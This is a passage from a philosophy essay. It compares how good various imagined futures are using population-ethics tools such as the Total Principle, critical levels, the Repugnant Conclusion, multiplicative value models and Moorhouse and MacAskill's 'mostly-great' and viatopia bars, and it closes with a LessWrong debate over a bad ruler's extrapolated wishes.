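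Suppose a new treatment in A would raise the 500 million from −60 to +20, but everyone else would have to give up five points of joy. The treatment would add 40 billion points and take away 47.5 billion, so under the Total Principle the miserable people should be left as they are. Comparing people one at a time favours the treatment, because a gain of 80 is much larger than a loss of 5. Counting suffering double would also favour it, by 70 billion to 47.5 billion.

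On Scanlon's newer view, the first question is whether the loss is relevant. Losing five points over a whole life is worse than missing a few minutes of football, so perhaps it should count for something. But it is very hard to imagine a joyful person justifying to a miserable one his preference for staying at +80 rather than dropping to +75. If A's people could provide the treatment and refused, they would be doing something seriously wrong. If there is no treatment, nobody has wronged the 500 million, but they are just as miserable.

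### Muzak and potatoes

In the best-known objection to the Total Principle, Parfit asks us to imagine an enormous population, Z, whose lives are barely worth living. Its people never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts). If each life in Z is worth one point, the Total Principle ranks Z above A once Z has just over 730 billion people. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion, because most people find it hard to believe that Z could be better than ten billion excellent lives.

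It is also hard to avoid. In one world, ten billion people live at +80. A second world also has ten billion people at +40, on a continent that nobody else can reach. These extra people are happy to be alive and harm no one, so it seems wrong to say they should never have existed. If some natural change then put all twenty billion people at +65, the worse-off half would gain 25 points each and the better-off half would lose only 15. This looks like an improvement, and it also makes people equal. We now seem committed to saying that twenty billion people at +65 are no worse than ten billion at +80. More steps of the same kind lead towards Z.

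A critical level of 20 blocks the conclusion, since each life in Z would count as −19. Parfit suggests a different way to avoid it. He first considers a choice between a century of ecstasy and living forever with only muzak and potatoes. He prefers the century, like those who would rather be Haydn than Crisp's oyster, and he denies that any number of drab days could be as good for him.

He then makes a similar claim, which he calls perfectionism, about whole societies. In the move towards Z, people lose the best things in life, such as the best art and the best relationships. Perhaps Mozart's music goes first, then Haydn's, and then Venice. A perfectionist can say that such a loss makes the outcome worse, even if the people it affects gain a great deal overall.

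Parfit admits that perfectionism sometimes seems crazy to him. It faces the same puzzle about small differences as Mill's higher pleasures, because Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, and other composers are nearly as good as Haydn. Parfit also describes another kind of life barely worth living, in which ecstasies only just make up for agonies. A huge population could live like that and keep all the best things, so perfectionism gives us no reason to reject that outcome.

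The view also leaves mostly open how widely people must share the best things. Parfit thinks Z would be less repugnant if everyone in it had one of the best experiences once in their life. But if the main worry is that Mozart's music might disappear, perhaps one orchestra would be enough, though that seems to do more for the music than for the hundred billion people who might never hear it.

A vast society of shallow pleasures needn't be as drab as Z. Suppose the hazy version of C has 100 billion people at +30, none of them miserable. Its total is 3,000 billion, about four times that of A. With a critical level of 20, its total is still higher, at 1,000 billion to A's 530 billion. A comes out ahead only if the critical level is above about 25. So anyone who thinks a huge amount of mild pleasure is a poor substitute for A must either set a critical level that high, which makes many quite happy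 lives count as bad additions, or give special value to what the shallow pleasures have displaced.

Perfectionists would choose the second option, but A has great suffering as well as great music. Parfit rejects the idea that preventing great suffering always matters less than preserving the best things, and he leaves open how a perfectionist should weigh the two. If A had no miserable people, it would be reasonable to prefer it to any number of people in a haze, but it is much harder to accept 500 million miserable lives for the sake of Mozart's music.

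### Animals and digital minds

The sums so far count only the human beings in A. The description of A doesn't mention animals, but its people might eat meat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and that this misery may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human lives over the past few centuries. Their common-sense utopia requires both happy people and minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings.

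If A kept 100 billion animals at −7.3 each, they would cancel out its entire total. At −60 each, about 12 billion would be enough, or little more than one for each person. A chicken may live for only a few weeks, and nobody knows how its suffering compares with a person's, so its life might deserve a number much closer to zero. But with this many animals, even a small negative number for each could decide whether A is good overall, and we can't work out that number from how joyful the people are.

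Some methods of comparing lives don't work well for animals. Scanlon says his theory covers only rational beings, who can accept or reject moral principles. He thinks animals' suffering gives us reasons it would be wrong to ignore, but he has no account of how those reasons fit with our other reasons.

Critical levels cause a different problem. Williamson argues that their defenders must choose between one level for all species and a separate level for each, and that both choices have bad implications. Suppose the best life a hen can have is +15. With a single level of 20, adding even the happiest hen makes the world worse. If hens have their own level of 5 and the level for people stays at 20, adding a hen at +15 improves the world but adding a person at +15 makes it worse, even though their lives are equally good for them.

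If digital minds can feel, they could affect the total even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any such minds would probably far outnumber biological ones. If people owned them like other software, they might suffer, or just be much worse off than they could have been. The machines that do all the work in a solved version of A might be digital minds that can feel.

Suppose there are a trillion of these machines. If each is at −1, A's total falls from 730 billion to −270 billion, and nobody could tell this by looking at the joyful people they serve. If each is at +1, the total rises to 1,730 billion, and most of the good in A belongs to the machines. But with a critical level of 20, each machine at +1 counts as −19, so a trillion of them would lower A's score from 530 billion to −18,470 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly note that happy but very short-lived beings, such as programs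 that run for only one task, might make a future bad on a critical-level view. On that view, A would score much higher if its machines felt nothing.

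## How good a future must be to count as good

Suppose A's machines feel nothing and its people keep no farm animals. Its average is then 73. A critic who compares A with the best future people could have had might call it a tragic waste, while a defender who compares it with a dead planet might call it wonderful, even if they agree about how well every person in A is doing.

People who call a future good may mean that it is better than no future at all, better than the world today, good enough, or close to the best anyone could achieve. A future of mostly joyful human lives meets some of these standards much more easily than others.

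### Better than nothing, and better than today

On most ways of adding up lives, A is better than no future at all. It fails this test only if suffering counts for more than about 25 times as much as joy, or if no amount of joy can make up for severe suffering. But the test is very easy to pass. Under the Total Principle, a future in which ten billion people have nothing but muzak and potatoes would also be better than no future.

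To use the second bar, we need to know how people are doing now. The best-known worldwide evidence comes from the polling company Gallup, whose surveys are the main source for the annual World Happiness Report. Each year, Gallup asks about 1,000 people in each of 136 countries to rate their life as a whole, from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best (Hess, 2026, *The world is growing happier — but not most Western countries*).

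The latest results are fairly encouraging. Happiness is still rising worldwide, according to Hess. Gallup (2026) reports that people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries, although their happiness fell by an average of 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) finds that positive emotions are twice as frequent as negative ones. Negative emotions are becoming more common in every region, but anger has become less frequent everywhere.

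These figures suggest that most people feel good more often than they feel bad, and we can use them to check whether people in a country rate their lives higher than they used to. But we can't use them to place today's lives on the scale we have used for A. Someone who feels good twice as often as she feels bad still has more misery than joy if her bad hours are three times as intense as her good ones. The life rating doesn't solve this problem, because its 0 stands for the worst possible life, and nobody knows how far above 0 a life that is neither good nor bad should be. Ratings also depend on what people can imagine. The people of A might rate their own lives a 7 because they can imagine much better lives than we can.

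Still, a world where 95% of people feel strong joy would almost certainly be better for people than this one. But if farm animals suffer so much that today's world is worse than nothing, a future could be better than today and still be worse than nothing.

Many moral traditions also imply that being better than today's world is a low bar. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that opponents of abortion see over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. People who care equally about everyone in the world see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Environmentalists, socialists and religious believers have their own complaints. All of these people can think the world has lost much of the value it could have had without thinking that extinction would be better.

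### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for choosing the first option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one. A woman selling her house may set a price she would be happy with and accept the first offer that reaches it. This is often sensible, because waiting for a better offer takes time and she might not get one. But if we count the delay and the risk, accepting that offer may be the best option she has.

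In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote defended a bolder kind of satisficing. He thought it could be reasonable to turn down something better even when taking it has no downside. Suppose you are at your desk after a good lunch, with free snacks in the fridge beside you. You would enjoy one, and it wouldn't spoil your dinner or harm your health, but you feel fine as you are and don't take one. Slote saw nothing irrational in that. He also argued that an act could be morally right if its consequences were good enough, even if another act would have had better ones.

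Philip Pettit, another philosopher, objected that someone who admits that one option is better, and could have it without giving anything up, has a reason to choose it and no reason to choose the other. Slote's snack example is a good reply when only the chooser misses out, and only on very little. It is less convincing when somebody chooses for other people. If the people of A discovered that they could cure the 500 million by pressing a button, without making anyone worse off, nobody could defend leaving the button alone by saying that an average of 73 is already good enough. If the button would instead raise the joyful people from +80 to +85, not pressing it would still be odd, but much easier to forgive.

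However, the objection is about which future to choose, and we can call a future good without choosing it over a better one. A soup can be good even if it needs salt. Similarly, A could count as good even though its people should keep improving it.

It is hard to decide where to set the bar. A passes if a good future needs an average of at least 70, since its average is 73. It fails if nobody's life can be worse than no life, because 500 million people have such lives. Omelas fails that standard too, because of a single child. Slote's idea doesn't help us choose between these standards. The reactions to the button suggest that most of us care more about the worst-off than about making joyful people even happier.

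### Value measured by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the highest of the four bars. Their best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of that best feasible future, and a near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90%. On their scale, going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%, so they don't treat 50% as a special point.

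The percentages come from comparisons between gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. To place any other future on the scale, we ask what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be exactly as good as having the other future for certain. If the answer is a probability *p*, then the value of that future is *p*, as a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures* explains. (Forethought is the research organisation that published the essay, and *Better Futures* is the series it belongs to.)

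Suppose A has 40% of the value of the best feasible future. We can then compare A for certain with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction:

Value of A for certain = 0.4

Value of the gamble = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

So the gamble is better, and any chance above 40% would have been enough. Most readers will find this hard to accept, since it means hoping for a gamble that could easily leave nobody alive rather than for a world where 9.5 billion people are certain to be joyful.

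The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't give us an independent reason to prefer the gamble. On this scale, saying that A has 40% of the value just means that A is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best future. So anyone who thinks A for certain is better than the 60–40 gamble must value A at more than 60%. She may be wrong about A, but she can't consistently accept the 40% figure and reject the gamble.

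She should check what is causing her reaction before trusting it. The gamble might sound terrible because it would be wrong to risk other people's lives. Forethought notes that we can think a gamble is better to hope for without thinking anyone should take it, since there may be strong moral reasons against taking large risks on behalf of others. She might also be picturing everyone alive today dying next week. Forethought's short summary of the essay defines the scale using an extinction a few hundred years away, so nobody now alive would have to die early.

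Even with that change, the authors share much of the reader's reaction. They say their intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they argue that this intuition is mistaken.

Some people may reject the scale itself. It requires that for any two futures or gambles, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks that A and the gamble are incommensurable can't give A a percentage. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a reasonable moral view may not allow such measurements and set those views aside. Readers who can use the scale seem right to doubt that A has only 40% until somebody gives a reason for a figure that low. The essay offers two kinds of reason. A joyful future could have flaws its people don't notice, and even a flawless society might be tiny compared with what was possible.

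### Flaws that happy people might not notice

The common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people at any time, ten times as many as A, living on Earth or beyond it. They are all wonderfully happy and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Hardly any animals or digital beings suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that this is at least a mostly-great future, because people can live the lives they want.

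They list many ways in which it might not be. Its people could ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. They could fill the world with almost identical, excellent lives. The first generation with enough power could fix its values forever without having thought hard about them. People could also engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they were highly satisfied with very mediocre circumstances. The people of D seem to have made this last mistake, and they may be unable to recognise it.

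Many of these choices have no option that is safe on every reasonable view. Digital beings without rights might be badly off, but if they all get the vote and quickly become the majority, human values might lose their influence, which would be a disaster on some views.

Happiness machines pose the same problem, since a future full of them could be nearly ideal on hedonism and nearly worthless on an objective list theory. Suppose, for illustration, that hedonists give that future 95% of the possible value and a future of rich human lives 5%, while list theorists give the opposite scores. A cautious civilisation might give half its resources to each. If value adds up across resources, the result would have 50% of the possible value on both theories, which would only just count as mostly great.

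Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be a product of several factors instead of a sum. Suppose A scores 0.8 out of 1 for each of happiness, autonomy, diversity and justice. Its average score is 0.8. But if we multiply the scores, we get:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A scores well on all four factors but still loses more than half of the value, because the scores are multiplied together. If the autonomy score were 0.1 and the other three were 1, the product would be only 0.1.

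Another model treats a future's value as the product of independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others reaches only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them reaches 0.48. In this model, a very good future would be rare if nobody aimed for it.

A similar calculation gives A a better result. A's score of 0.41 is a share of a perfect future, in which every factor is 1, but the standard is the best feasible future, which isn't perfect. With four random factors, a future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.79. A's score is about 52% of that, so A would narrowly count as mostly great by the essay's definition.

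It is harder to say whether we should multiply at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future to a person who has everything except good mental health. If he is severely depressed, his life may be closer to an average one than to the best, even if he has money, friends and a strong body. Depression is a good example of a flaw that spoils other goods, because it makes them hard to enjoy.

Other flaws are less destructive. Jana, the sister who swims and laughs and never attempts anything difficult, would score close to 0 for achievement. If we multiplied her joy by that score, her life would be worth almost nothing, although she seems to be missing only a little. We could instead let the achievement factor run from 0.8 to 1, so that a complete lack of achievement reduces the value of her life by a fifth. A future without much achievement would then be much less likely to lose most of its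 value.

The result also depends on how we divide the factors. Suppose someone splits autonomy into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, and gives A 0.8 for each. The total falls from 0.41 to 0.33, although nothing in A has changed. A more careful person would give each part about 0.89, so that their product stayed at 0.8. So the multiplication is a useful warning against neglecting something important, but it can't show that A has 41% of the possible value.

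### Easygoing and fussy views

The other argument in *No Easy Eutopia* sorts moral views by how easy they make it to reach a mostly-great future, and doesn't depend on a list of flaws. On an easygoing view, many different futures are close in value to the best one, while on a fussy view very few are. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest calling a view fussy if it implies that a mostly-great future has, say, less than a 1% chance of happening, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

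Unbounded views, which put no upper limit on how good a world can be, are usually fussy. The most plausible of them are linear, so twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, if each of the other galaxies could have held something just as good. A, with ten billion people, would have almost none of the best future's value.

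Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, but they cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If some possible minds could feel joys much greater than ours, then galaxies full of people at +80 might still waste most of what was possible.

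Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views, which put a limit on value, are fussy too. A limit may seem more sensible because it lets a future be nearly as good as possible without using every star. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity can probably change the total value only slightly, because the universe is so large and may contain so many other civilisations. Over such a small change, a curve that levels off is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice.

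We could instead put the limit on the difference humanity makes. It then matters a great deal whether we apply the limit to the good and the bad separately or subtract the bad from the good first. A, for example, has 760 billion points of joy and 30 billion points of misery. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of *x* billion points of joy is *x* ÷ (*x* + 30), which approaches 1 as *x* grows but never reaches it, and that misery counts in the same way with a minus sign.

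Adding separately: 760 ÷ 790 − 30 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46

Subtracting first: 730 ÷ 760 ≈ 0.96

Under the first method, A falls just short of a mostly-great future, because more joy could add almost no value while the misery still counts heavily. Under the second, A is nearly as good as a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think adding good and bad things separately is more natural. They calculate that a civilisation spread across the reachable universe could then fall below the 50% mark if it used as little as one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things.

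Subtracting first gives an easygoing view, but it has a strange result. Imagine a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of equally great misery, which cancel out. If a single common-sense utopia counts as mostly great, adding one around one star would turn the whole from no better than extinction into a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. Their case against this one is strong at such a vast scale. It is less clear that we should therefore doubt an easygoing judgement about A by itself, where joy exceeds misery by more than 20 to 1.

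Someone who is unsure which view is right might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with made-up values:

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

If the three views are equally likely to be right, the common-sense utopia averages about 0.53, which only just makes it mostly great. But this average assumes, for no obvious reason, that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Because this method always sets the best feasible future at 1, this discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view,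 in choices about things of a known size, to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

Other methods give the unbounded view more influence, which can reverse a decision. One option in the essay offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The other offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the first option, another method makes them nearly equal, and a third strongly favours the second. The essay leaves open which method is right, so a precise percentage for A would be misleading, even for someone who accepts everything else in the essay.

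A low percentage also doesn't mean that people are doing badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures far below the best would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". On a linear view, A's percentage would fall if astronomers found that humanity could reach another billion galaxies, but a woman at +80 in A would still be at +80.

### Whether to aim for the best

Even if a near-best future is possible, aiming for it may not be sensible. *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching one to sailing to a small island. In an online exchange, a reader told Moorhouse that he would rather think of society as the ship, already drifting through better and worse waters. The reader agreed that the island was small, but he thought this made us likely to miss it, so we should concentrate on improving the ship and reaching better waters nearby.

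Moorhouse accepted much of this. He said it matters how well things go on the ship before it reaches the island, or after it misses, and that the route itself might matter too. He also agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be a terrible one, such as concentrating all power in a few hands and hoping those people make the right decisions. He meant only that it is generally worth asking whether an action makes a great future more likely, not that anyone had to adopt whatever plan gave the highest chance of one. Even the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one to choose.

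He hoped that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements would mostly lead to the same decisions, since both give us reason to oppose concentrated power. The reader replied with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best possible future. If Gaus is right, people will sometimes have to choose between the two. For example, the people of A might make everyone slightly happier next year by closing a research institute that could have discovered a much better way to live.

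MacAskill later proposed a different kind of goal, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes it as a society heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody there yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but can tell that a good education will keep her options open. He argues that planning a perfect society has a bad record, because later generations have found most of the plans appalling. Solving the most urgent problems one at a time is safer, but he thinks it is not enough to guide people through the arrival of AI far more capable than any human, when they will face many large problems at once and must decide which to tackle first.

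His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, peaceful cooperation and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to be able to reflect on their values, and good arguments would have to win out over time. They wouldn't need to agree in advance on whether hedonism is true.

A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. By this definition alone, a society with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify. That is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's list, which includes a low risk of catastrophe, so the list seems a better guide to what he means.

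The idea makes a difference to how we compare A and D. Suppose both would have a value of 0.4 if they stayed as they are, but the people of A are still arguing about how to live and have a 30% chance of finding their way to the best feasible future. A's expected value is then:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

Society A is a viatopia, but society D is not if its people will never look for anything better. Even a hedonist who thinks everyone in both societies is doing equally well today has a reason to prefer A, because its people may one day discover greater joys.

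### A bad ruler's considered wishes

A 2026 dispute on LessWrong, an online forum, shows that people can disagree about a future partly because they set different bars for a good one. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, considers what would happen if a ruler he regards as bad could shape the whole future. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", here means roughly what someone would want if he were wiser, knew all the relevant facts and no longer had to fight to stay in power.

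Habryka thinks that a lot of the cruelty of dictators comes from what they must do to stay in power. He expects that without that pressure, the vast majority of people, including most of those we call bad, would want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. A ruler might still torture his enemies, which would be terrible. But Habryka argues that this would outweigh the good in such a future only if the ruler kept creating new people to torture, which very few people would want after careful thought. He concludes that the result would probably be pretty good, "especially compared to nothingness or inhuman values". That comparison is the first bar, and Habryka isn't claiming that the ruler's future would be close to the best, since he says elsewhere in the essay that he would rather have one based on his own values.

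Thane Ruthenis, who replied to the essay, judges the ruler's future by the same bar and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake and might still want to after reflection, and that giving Putin such power would be worse in expectation than extinction. But he also describes a selfish ruler who saves nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a small society around him. He objects to that future partly because it would contain astronomically less flourishing than it could have, which means it fails the fourth bar. Habryka could agree with that objection and still think the future was better than nothing.

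Another commenter cares more about preventing eternal torture than about creating any amount of good. Habryka asked whether such a person would refuse a life that was wonderful except for a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The commenter answered that one very long torture may be worse than a huge number of separate moments of torture, and that good things in one life may not make up for bad things in another. The second point is why it was hard to treat A's misery like the bad days of a single person. If the commenter is right, even a future with vastly more joy than A could fail the lowest bar.

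Some people in the debate worried about a ruler who creates people to admire him. Habryka thinks that beings designed purely to admire someone would probably lack whatever makes people suffer. That would be reassuring if they loved their lives, like the people of D. But if they felt nothing at all, filling a galaxy with them would be no better for them than leaving it empty.
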